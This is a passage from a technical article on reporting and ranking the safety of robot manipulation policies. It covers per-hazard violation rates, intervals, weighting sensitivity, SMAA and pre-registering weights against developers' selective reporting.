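In the simplest version, a step with cost $c$ changes the budget from $\delta$ to $\delta' = (\delta - c)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 reduces a budget of 5 to about 4.04. This rule enforces the limit only when actions have predictable outcomes, so Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity when outcomes are random.

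When there are several kinds of cost, a vector with a separate budget for each kind replaces the single budget. A robot that has used up its collision budget then can't use what remains of its overshoot budget to cover more collisions.

Checking the entries one at a time doesn't show whether a policy can meet every budget at once, though. An arm might have to either hit a cupboard or cross a forbidden zone. Each budget is achievable by itself, but no policy can meet both.

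When a policy takes budgets as inputs, the evaluator has to report the budget vector used in the test, because the same network may behave quite differently with another vector.

### SafeVLA and VLA-Arena

Two well-known VLA safety projects from 2025 use cumulative costs. SafeVLA trains policies under safety constraints in a simulated environment called Safety-CHORES. Fan and colleagues describe its safety signal as a cumulative violation cost defined only for that environment. VLA-Arena is a benchmark of 170 tasks, with five suites devoted to safety. According to Fan and colleagues, each task's definition includes formal safety constraints, but the benchmark outputs a single cost summed along the robot's path.

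VLA-Arena's task files thus contain distinctions that are lost in its total cost, whereas Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each hazard alongside the aggregate. Fan and colleagues also list both projects' thresholds as unspecified in public descriptions.

### What a usable report contains

For each constraint, a reader needs to know how often the robot broke it, how far past the threshold it went and for how long. The threshold and its unit belong in the same table. Policy C's report could look like this, for 100 episodes:

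| Constraint | Threshold | Episodes in violation (95% interval) | Peak excess | Duration of each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-limit overshoot | Soft limit | 2% (0.6–7.0%) | 0.02 rad | 5 steps |
| Keep-out-zone entry | Zone boundary | 2% (0.6–7.0%) | 30 mm | 10 steps |
| Collision | 200 N | 8% (4.1–15.0%) | 60 N | 1 step |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which Fan and colleagues also use because they remain reliable for proportions near 0 or 100%. An observed rate of zero also needs an interval, because a policy with no self-collisions in 200 episodes could still have a true rate as high as 1.9%. Intervals for individual tasks can be very wide. For example, OpenVLA was safe in 35% of its 20 attempts to pick up a bowl next to a cookie box, with an interval from 18% to 57%.

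For depths, which don't follow a simple distribution, Fan and colleagues use a bootstrap. They resample the episodes with replacement 10,000 times and measure how much the average changes. The resulting interval describes one trained policy. Moghimi and Ávila Pires calculate theirs across five training runs, which shows how much retraining the policy would change the result. A report should state which kind of interval it gives.

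Medians can hide long violations. In the LIBERO episodes with excessive force, the median share of steps above the limit was 0.8%, but in the worst tenth of those episodes it was at least 16.7%. For displaced objects on RoboCasa-365, the corresponding figures were 19.6% and 98.2%. Reporting a high percentile beside the median shows both the typical violation and the long ones.

Results for four policies on one LIBERO suite show why the rates need to be separate. Each policy ran 200 episodes.

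| Policy | Unsafe episodes | Excessive force | Displaced object | Self-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 22.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| SmolVLA | 22.5% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 24.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25.5% | 2.0% | 25.5% | 2.0% |

The overall violation rates of OpenVLA and π0.5 are within four percentage points of each other, but OpenVLA's most common violation is the robot hitting itself, while almost all of π0.5's are displaced objects. A developer would have to fix these in different ways, and a buyer with a crowded worktop might care much more about displaced objects.

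The report also needs the task success rate, preferably divided into safe and unsafe successes.

### Zero and not applicable

A rate of zero means the robot could have broken a rule and did not, while a dash should mean the rule didn't apply or nobody could measure it. Fan and colleagues use tags to decide whether a rule applies and can be measured. The tags describe the signals a simulator provides, what the task involves, and the object. A rule is active only if all its required tags are present and none of its excluding tags are.

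The wine-rack task, for example, requires a tilt of about 60°, so a tag switches off the 15° limit. The tilt rule doesn't apply to an empty bowl or a sealed carton either, because neither can spill. The rules on displacement and on force between arm and furniture don't apply in drawer-opening tasks, because the robot has to pull on the furniture and move it. The software records an inactive rule as null and does not count it as kept.

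The denominator can greatly change a violation rate. On RoboCasa-365, robots broke the tilt rule in 46.9% of the 2,700 episodes where it applied. Fan and colleagues divide by all 8,100 episodes in their table of rates for each policy, which gives an average of 15.6% over the nine policies. Both figures are correct and describe the same violations, but comparing one policy's 46.9% with another's 15.6% would badly mislead a reader.

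The same problem arose on a smaller scale in their tests with a real SO-101 arm. The target object slipped or fell in 6 of the 40 rollouts, or 15%. It could slip only in the 28 rollouts where the arm lifted it, and the rate among those was 21%. The arm had no calibrated force or torque sensing, so the tests could not evaluate the force and torque rules. Reporting them as zero would have implied, without evidence, that the arm followed those rules.

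Tags can also exclude too much. One LIBERO task asks the robot to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. Turning the knob moves part of the scene, so the displacement rule is off for the whole episode, even while the robot carries the pot and could knock something over. Fan and colleagues accept this loss to avoid false violations. Switching the rule off only while the robot turns the knob would be more precise, but the software would have to detect when each phase begins and ends.

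### Policies that never act

A robot that does nothing breaks few rules. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *ManiGuard*, using 200 simulated household tasks such as retrieving an object from clutter or putting a lid on a container before moving it. They call a rollout engaged once any part of the arm touches a task-relevant object. Each policy ran 3,000 rollouts across the original tasks and four altered versions of each.

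On the original tasks, three policies that had not been trained on the benchmark looked safe in 78% to 83% of rollouts but completed the task in fewer than 2%. The robots did not engage at all in half to four-fifths of the apparently safe rollouts, and when they did engage, they broke a safety rule 30% to 54% of the time.

The overall violation rate is the product of two figures:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

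After training on safe demonstrations, π0.5 engaged in 84% of rollouts instead of 41%, and its violation rate when engaged fell from 54% to 21%. Because it engaged more often, its overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. Two other policies, π0 and SmolVLA, also had lower violation rates when engaged, but they engaged so much more often that their overall rates rose, from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA.

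A report should include both rates. The rate among engaged rollouts prevents an idle policy from getting credit for safety, but the overall rate is closer to what people around the robot would experience. The engaged rate can also be misleading when comparing policies that engage on different tasks. A policy that touches objects only in easy scenes could look safer than one that attempts everything.

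The definition of engagement has to fit the hazard. Peng and colleagues don't count violations that occur before a policy first touches a relevant object, so that it isn't penalized for a scene that starts out unsafe. No violations occurred before first contact in their experiments, so the rule didn't affect their results. But an arm can sweep through a keep-out zone without touching anything, and this rule would exclude that violation. For zone entry, an evaluator could instead define engagement as starting with the arm's first substantial movement.

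Inactivity isn't a problem in every benchmark. Fan and colleagues looked for rollouts in which the robot failed safely without ever touching anything. They found none in 70 of their 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and at most 7.2% in the others. On LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 together, 58% of failed attempts broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

### Objections to separate reporting

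Buyers choosing a product and people ranking policies on a leaderboard both want a single number. Peng and colleagues report the share of rollouts that complete the task without any violation, which avoids weighting one hazard against another. Their trained policies scored between 7.5% and 29.8%. However, this measure treats a minor violation the same as a severe one. A leaderboard could also rank policies by task success and list only those that meet the budget for every constraint.

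Neither solution removes the need to report a separate figure for each hazard, because readers can compute a weighted sum from those figures but cannot recover them from the sum. If one policy dominates another, the figures are enough to rank them. Otherwise, a buyer who must choose one has to weigh the hazards against each other, and it seems better to do that with the separate figures available.

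Another objection is that more constraints mean more chances to fail. If a robot breaks each of three rules in 3% of episodes, independently of the others, about 9% of its episodes are unsafe. With eight such rules the figure is about 22%, though the robot breaks each rule no more often. Overall rates are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of rules, or between tasks within a benchmark when the number varies. Fan and colleagues, for example, apply between three and seven rules to each task. When each constraint has its own entry in a vector, adding a rule leaves the existing entries unchanged, which makes old and new results easier to compare.

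Testing more budgets also makes a policy that meets them all more likely to fail by chance. If a policy meets eight budgets, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the policy will fail at least one test about a third of the time. Extra budgets don't make a policy that exceeds one of them more likely to pass, because it still has to get lucky on that budget's test. The best remedy is to run more episodes.

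Overlapping constraints can also count one event twice. In the LIBERO table above, SmolVLA's three rates add up to 33.5%, but only 22.5% of its episodes were unsafe, which means many unsafe episodes violated more than one constraint. On RoboCasa-365, some overlap is unavoidable because every violation of the arm-furniture force limit also violates the peak contact force limit.

Safety-Gymnasium's costs overlap too. With budgets of 25, the three components in CarGoal2 add up to 30.16, while the benchmark's total is 27.85. The difference probably comes from steps with several violations, which the total counts only once.

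An evaluator can check how much a new rule repeats the old ones by calculating a phi coefficient, which is 1 when two rules flag exactly the same episodes and 0 when their flags are unrelated. Fan and colleagues did this for the rule on twisting loads that they tried and left out of the score, and found that it flagged mostly different episodes. For three policies, its coefficient was 0.31, 0.40 and 0.49 with the force rule, between 0.23 and 0.35 with the self-collision rule, and between −0.07 and 0.13 with the rule on displaced objects.

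The margins behind those flags were much more similar to the contact-force margins, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89, because the simulator derives both from the same contacts. A score that added the two margins could count much of the same contact twice, even though the yes-or-no rates contain distinct information.

Overlap between constraints does less harm when a report lists each constraint separately with its own budget, because no entry is added to another. It misleads only readers who add up the rates or count the failed budgets. Those readers could correct for the overlap if the report also gave the share of episodes with any violation and how often each pair of constraints is violated together.

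## Testing whether the weights decide which policy looks safest

Once a report gives a separate figure for each hazard, anyone can apply their own severity weights and see which policy has the lowest total. For the invented policies, three sets of weights produce three different winners. The table gives the weights for one step of overshoot, zone entry and collision, in that order. The second and third sets come from the expected-harm estimates for a quieter and a busier workplace.

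| Weights | A | B | C | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 411 | 172 | 38 | C |
| 1:1:100 | 510 | 370 | 830 | B |
| 1:5:100 | 550 | 970 | 910 | A |

An evaluator who publishes only one row should therefore check how far the weights could move before the winner changes.

### Break-even ratios

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't affect the ranking, so the weight of overshoot can stay at 1. Let $k$ be the weight of a step of zone entry and $c$ the weight of a step of collision. The totals are then

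$$T_A = 400 + 10k + c, \qquad T_B = 20 + 150k + 2c, \qquad T_C = 10 + 20k + 8c.$$

Comparing them in pairs gives three conditions:

- A beats B when $140k + c > 380$.
- A beats C when $10k + 7c > 390$.
- B beats C when $6c > 10 + 130k$.

If zone entry and overshoot have equal weight ($k = 1$), C looks safest when a collision step counts for less than about 23 overshoot steps ($c < 23$), B looks safest between 23 and 240, and A looks safest above 240. At $k = 5$, C looks safest when $c$ is below about 49, and A looks safest above that. The three boundaries meet at $k \approx 2.34$ and $c \approx 52.4$, where every policy has a total of about 476. B can look safest only if a step of zone entry counts for less than about 2.34 steps of overshoot.

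A break-even ratio is the exchange rate at which two policies tie. If policies $i$ and $j$ differ on only two hazards, $a$ and $b$, and each policy is better on one of them, the ratio is

$$\frac{w_b}{w_a} = \frac{x_{a,i} - x_{a,j}}{x_{b,j} - x_{b,i}},$$

where $x_{a,i}$ is policy $i$'s figure for hazard $a$. With more hazards, the evaluator has to fix the other weights first or give the whole boundary, as above.

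People who can't agree on a weight can often still agree on which side of a break-even ratio it falls. With $c = 100$, for example, A and B tie at $k = 2$. In the expected-harm estimate, $k$ was 500 times the chance that a person is present, so the policies tie when that chance is 0.4%. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether the true chance is 1% or 3%, because A wins in both cases.

The boundaries also show why a weight is a poor guide to how much a hazard affects the result. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indices such as university rankings, compares the weights designers assign with each component's actual influence. In a weighted sum, that influence also depends on how much the policies differ on that component. The three policies differ by up to 390 steps of overshoot but only 7 of collision, so with equal weights, overshoot can change the totals about 56 times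 as much.

### Policies that no weights can make safest

A dominated policy cannot have the lowest total when all weights are positive, because every term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term for the policy that dominates it, and at least one is larger. If the evaluator gives a hazard zero weight, the two policies may tie.

Some policies can't have the lowest total under any weights, even though no other policy dominates them. Suppose a fourth invented policy, D, has 210 steps of overshoot, 18 of zone entry and 5 of collision. None of the other three dominates D, because it has less overshoot than A and less zone entry than B or C. But the average of A's and C's figures is 205, 15 and 4.5, which is lower than D's on all three hazards. D's total is therefore higher than the average of A's and C's totals whatever the weights, so at least one of those two policies always has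 a lower total than D.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives a simpler example with two criteria on which lower scores are better. Three models score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The middle model wins with equal weights, and whenever the first criterion has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight. If it scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, neither of the others would dominate it, but it could never win, because one of them always has a weighted score of 0.5 or less.

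This is a limitation of weighted sums. Someone who wants to avoid a very poor figure on any hazard might reasonably prefer D to both A and C. A priority order can also exclude compromise policies, as it did with B. An evaluator who wants to keep considering them needs a different rule, such as separate budgets.

### OpenVLA and π0.5

Published results can be just as sensitive to the weights. The next table adds up the violation rates that Fan and colleagues found for two of the policies compared earlier on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, with 200 episodes per policy.

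| Rule broken | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Bystander displacement | 10.0% | 23.5% |
| Self-collision | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Sum with equal weights | 23.5 | 24.5 |

Force adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect their order. If displacement has weight 1 and self-collision has weight $s$, OpenVLA has the lower total when $10 + 12.5s < 23.5$, or $s < 1.08$. The order flips when a self-collision counts for more than 1.08 displaced objects. At $s = 3$, OpenVLA's total is 48.5 and the other policy's is 24.5. At $s = 1/3$, the totals are about 15.2 and 24.5.

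Some episodes included both violations, so OpenVLA's rates sum to 23.5% although only 22.0% of its episodes were unsafe. The equal-weight gap of one percentage point is well within noise, since its standard error is about four points. A rough 95% interval for the break-even ratio is 0.6 to 2.1. The data don't show which policy is safer to someone who considers the two violations about equally bad, but they do separate the policies for someone who considers one three times as bad as the other.

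The ranking also depends on which episodes an evaluator scores. All 25 of OpenVLA's episodes with a self-collision on this suite were among its 33 failures. An evaluator who scored only successes would find 18 unsafe episodes for OpenVLA and 47 for π0.5, and no weight on self-collision could change that order. But scoring only successes would ignore most of the episodes in which OpenVLA behaved badly, and OpenVLA would look safer because it failed in them.

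Fan and colleagues give these rates for 18 policies, most of which can't rank safest under any weights. VLA-Adapter, with rates of 0.5% for force, 7.5% for displacement and 0.5% for self-collision, dominates 13 of them, including OpenVLA. MolmoAct2 dominates another. That leaves VLA-Adapter, MolmoAct2, InternVLA-M1 and π0.5. π0.5 could rank safest only under extreme weights, with one self-collision counting for more than 42 displaced objects. VLA-Adapter would dominate π0.5 too, but it had one self-collision in 200 episodes and π0.5 had none.

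The top two policies are much closer. VLA-Adapter has the lowest equal-weight sum, 8.5 against 9.0 for InternVLA-M1, and the gap is again one episode in 200. InternVLA-M1 had no force violations, so it ranks first if a force violation has more than twice the weight of each other type.

Some comparisons come out the same however the task groups are weighted. Lyu and colleagues give cumulative costs for their strongest and weakest policies, OpenVLA-oft and ACT, on five groups of tasks. ACT's cost is between 2.1 and 2.4 times OpenVLA-oft's in every group, so no positive weighting of the groups could give ACT the lower overall cost. Each cost also depends on unpublished hazard weights, and a different choice of those could, in principle, change the figures for each group.

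### Rankings in SafeVLA-Bench

Even without explicit weights, the choice of safety measure can reverse a ranking. On RoboCasa-365, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, at 12.3% of episodes, but the worst Violation Severity Index, at 0.318. The index also includes violations in failed episodes. π0 completed only 32.4% of its episodes, so it had few chances to succeed unsafely, but it broke a rule in 55.9% of all episodes. Its violations were also more severe than π0.5's, averaging 0.57 per unsafe episode compared with 0.40. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first of the nine by task success but sixth by the share of safe episodes.

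Fan and colleagues tested how far such rankings depend on their thresholds. They rescored the same rollouts with different limits for force, displacement, tilt and torque, and compared the new rankings with the originals using Kendall's rank correlation. This measure looks at every pair of policies and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

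$\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Fan and colleagues use $\tau_b$, a version that adjusts for ties. For the invented policies, any two of the three rankings in the opening table disagree on two of the three pairs, so $\tau = -1/3$.

Six moderate changes each multiplied one threshold by between 0.5 and 2.5, and the mean correlation across them was 0.84. With 18 policies and no ties, that would mean about 12 of the 153 pairs had switched order. The top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 combinations of suite, threshold change and safety measure. Fan and colleagues conclude from this that the rankings are largely stable under moderate changes.

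The average makes the result look stronger than it is. Their breakdown shows that in 33 of the 90 combinations, the new threshold changed no scores, so the correlation was automatically 1. Doubling the torque limit, for example, had no effect. Across the other 57, the mean correlation was 0.75, and the top policy stayed the same in 39.

Force mattered most. The next table shows the changes that moved rankings by safety rate, the share of episodes with no violation.

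| Change | Correlation with original ranking | Suites with the same top policy |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit halved to 100 N | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
| Force limit raised 2.5 times to 500 N | 0.68 | 0 of 5 |
| Displacement limit doubled to 10 mm | 0.83 | 5 of 5 |
| Tilt limit raised to 20° | 0.96 | 5 of 5 |
| Tilt limit raised to 30° | 0.87 | 4 of 5 |

Raising the force limit to 500 N changed the top policy in all five suites. Some of these may be new ties, which Fan and colleagues count as changes. The looser limit makes ties more likely because it brings many policies closer to a perfect score. The average safety rate on LIBERO rose from 78.1% to 87.0%. But the top policy by the severity index stayed the same in three of the five suites.

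A correlation of 0.84 is somewhat reassuring for a buyer who wants to avoid the worst policies, but not for one who wants the safest, because Kendall's correlation counts a swap between first and second place the same as one between tenth and eleventh. If only the best two of 18 policies changed places, the correlation would still be 0.987.

The test also varied thresholds, not severity weights. Loosening the force limit is a little like lowering the weight on force, because fewer force violations count. Its effect on the top policy suggests that weights could matter too. But loosening the limit removes only mild violations, while a lower weight would make both mild and severe ones count less. The safety rate has no weights to vary, because one violation of any kind makes an episode unsafe. Anyone who combines the published rates into a weighted total therefore has to test those weights separately.

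### Sampling the weights

When nobody can justify one set of weights, an evaluator can try thousands. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) did this for a leaderboard that averages six test scores for each of 4,576 language models. They drew 10,000 sets of positive weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. When every such set was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven.

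Sha and Zhao also found that when they dropped one of the six tests, the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.946 with the original, but the leader fell to fourth. The choice of scores affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. An evaluator of robot policies should therefore also try leaving out each hazard in turn.

Some rankings depend less on the weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine measures for 13 models. When any one measure was dropped, the same three models stayed on top, and the new ranking's correlation with the original was at least 0.974, the value that one swapped pair out of 78 would give. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how language models adjust their tone to a prompt. The same four models ranked highest under every combined score tried, but the order of the first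 three depended on the weights, so the paper names no winner.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) formalizes this kind of sampling. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen proposed it in *SMAA* (1998) for groups whose members don't want to state their preferences. For each option, SMAA finds the weights that would make it win, whereas the usual method starts with given weights and finds the winner. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes the method as using one probability distribution over the weights and, if the measurements are uncertain, another over the measurements.

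The distribution over the weights can determine which policy looks safest. The next table gives the share of weightings under which each invented policy looks safest, calculated from the boundaries above. In the last two rows, ranges that span equal ratios are equally likely, so a collision weight between 10 and 100 is as probable as one between 100 and 1,000.

| Distribution of weights | A | B | C |
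|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights that add up to 1, all equally likely | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Zone entry 1–10, collision 10–1,000 (overshoot = 1) | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Zone entry 1–10, collision 50–500 (overshoot = 1) | 82% | 17% | Under 1% |

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to a ranking of countries, notes that analysts can use a uniform distribution when they know nothing about the weights. For these policies, that apparently neutral choice makes C almost certain to rank first. It gives a collision step more than 100 times the weight of an overshoot step in only about 1% of draws, so it nearly rules out the weights derived from expected harm. A uniform distribution is better suited to criteria already scaled to comparable ranges than to raw counts of steps.

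Testing weights over a narrow range can make a ranking look more secure than it is, because such a test mostly shows that small changes have small effects. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on their preparation for possible artificial sentience, varied its two largest weights by five percentage points and found a rank correlation above 0.99 with the original ranking. A more extreme redistribution of the weights still gave a correlation of 0.957, but it moved ten jurisdictions to a different tier.

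### Ranks and central weights

*SMAA-2*, which Lahdelma and Salminen published in 2001, extends the analysis from first place to every rank. They were concerned that counting only wins can favour extreme options and hide good compromises. The share of weightings that puts an option in a given place is its rank acceptability index. For the range with collision weights from 10 to 1,000, the indices are:

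| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| B | 12% | 57% | 31% |
| C | 32% | 14% | 54% |

B seldom ranks first, but it usually ranks second and ranks last much less often than C. A group that couldn't agree on weights might still choose A, which ranks first most often and last least often.

SMAA-2 also gives each option a central weight vector, the average of all the weights that make it win. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes this as showing which weights would justify putting an option first. Under the uniform distribution, B's central weights are roughly 1:0.1:6.5. Anyone who thinks entering a forbidden zone is at least as bad as slightly overshooting a joint limit would reject those weights. But B also wins at 1:1:100, so the average can misrepresent the range of views that support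 a policy. The boundary conditions are more informative and, with three hazards, just as easy to publish.

An evaluator who samples weights for many rules should first group the rules that measure the same thing. SafeVLA-Bench has eight rules, three of them about contact force. If the evaluator draws eight weights from a uniform distribution, force receives three-eighths of the total weight on average, compared with one-eighth for displacement. To avoid this imbalance, the evaluator can draw one weight for each group and divide it among the rules in that group.

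### Resampling the episodes

Even with fixed weights, another 100 episodes might produce a different winner. An evaluator can estimate how often this would happen by applying the bootstrap to the totals. If the policies faced the same starting positions, each resample should use the same episodes for all of them, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel. Fan and colleagues' RoboCasa-365 policies fall into two groups with different starting positions, so comparisons between the groups can't use matched episodes.

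The next table compares the winner with the runner-up for each set of weights in the opening example. The standard errors treat the policies' episodes as independent.

| Weights | Winner and runner-up | Gap in total cost | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | C, B | 134 | 67 |
| 1:1:100 | B, A | 140 | 186 |
| 1:5:100 | A, C | 360 | 298 |

Only C's lead with equal weights is about twice its standard error. The large collision weight that makes A or B win also makes the result noisier, because much of the total then comes from a few collisions. One more collision for B would add 100 to its total and remove most of its lead over A. If the rates stayed the same, B's lead at 1:1:100 would reach twice its standard error after about 700 episodes per policy.

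The hazards that deserve the most weight are usually the rarest, so a total that reflects harm well needs far more data to produce a steady ranking than one that doesn't. Lowering the collision weight would make the ranking steadier, but the total would no longer reflect harm as well.

SMAA handles both kinds of uncertainty by drawing a set of weights and a resample of the episodes together, thousands of times, and counting how often each policy ranks safest. The evaluator should also report the results of varying only the weights and only the episodes. More testing will help if the top-ranked policy changes mainly with the episodes, but not if it changes mainly with the weights, in which case someone has to make a judgement about harm.

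### Choosing weights after the results

A developer who has seen the results can calculate which weights favour its policy and then find a reason for them. C's developer could add up the violations without weights and call the total neutral. B's developer could assume a quiet workplace, and A's developer could assume a busy one. Each reason is plausible, and a reader who sees only one of the three reports can't tell that the developer chose the weights after seeing the results. A computer can test a million weightings in seconds, so if any weights make a developer's policy look safest, the developer will find them.

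The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that combine many measures into one score, warns that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence. It also describes the "benefit of the doubt" method, which derives separate weights for each country from the data. If this method gave policies A, B and C their own most favourable weights, all three would rank first.

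To prevent this, the evaluator registers the weights, or their ranges and sampling distribution, in a dated public document before testing begins. Whoever publishes the results must then use those weights. If the weights contain a mistake, such as a weight meant for each blow but applied to each step, the evaluator can publish a corrected total beside the registered one and explain the difference.

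The record has to cover more than the weights, because a developer who can't change the collision weight could still raise a severe anchor, leave out a hazard or count events instead of steps. With equal weights, counting events instead of steps is enough to put policy B ahead of policy C.

Registering the weights doesn't make them right. A developer who knows from earlier tests that its robot rarely overshoots but often hits things can register a low collision weight and still comply fully. Weights therefore have more authority if they are set by someone with no stake in the ranking, or by the people who would be exposed to the robot.

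Developers can use published weights to decide what to optimise. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares ways of combining test scores and finds the ordinary average among the easiest to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks can change the leaderboard. Averaging each model's share of pairwise wins is harder to exploit, since a developer has to overtake rivals on many tasks, but the result depends on which rivals take part. A robot developer could likewise train a policy to avoid the most heavily weighted hazard and neglect the rest. Keeping the registered weights sealed with an independent party until testing ends would reduce that incentive, at least in the first round.

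Repeated testing adds a statistical problem. Allouah and Duchi studied developers who submit many models to the same hidden test set and choose each new model after seeing earlier results. With one fixed weighting, this is the ordinary leaderboard problem, and the number of test examples needed grows only slowly with the number of submissions. When users can ask for the best model under any weighting, many more models count as a new best, and developers learn something about the test set from each one. In the worst case, the number of test examples needed then grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit.

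Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the risk with deliberate attacks on four sets of language-model results. A false winner is a model that ranks first on the reused test data but not on fresh data. When the attacker saw only a single average score, and only when a submission set a new record, it produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average. When it saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominated, the figure was 95%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

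Reporting each hazard separately has a drawback, since it gives developers more figures to tune their policies to. That doesn't justify hiding the figures. It is better to keep some tasks in reserve, use them rarely, and check a claimed winner on them before announcing it.

### A procedure for evaluators

The OECD's advice is to state the objectives at the outset, vary the plausible weights, and report each rank with its uncertainty. For robot safety costs, that leads to six steps:

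1. Before testing, register the hazards, thresholds, counting rule and number of episodes, and say whether each weight applies to a step, an event or an episode.
2. Register a plausible range for each exchange rate, the reason for it, and the distribution for drawing weights from it.
3. Run the tests and publish the figures for each hazard.
4. Draw at least 10,000 sets of weights and report how often each policy takes each rank.
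5. Repeat the draws with resampled episodes, and leave out each hazard in turn.
6. Publish the break-even ratios between the leading policies, with intervals.

The registration should also state when the evaluator will name a winner, for example only if one policy comes first in 95% of the combined draws. With the wider of the two collision ranges, A comes first in 57% of draws even before resampling, so the evaluator would not name a winner. The evaluator could still report that A beats B if a collision step counts for more than 240 overshoot steps, or if a zone-entry step counts for more than 2.7.

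Readers who disagree with the registered ranges can insert their own weights. *Ratings and rankings* points out that an outside analysis of a finished index may reveal features its developers hadn't noticed. Readers can do such an analysis only if the evaluator has published the separate figures, and they also need the results of each episode to repeat the resampling step.
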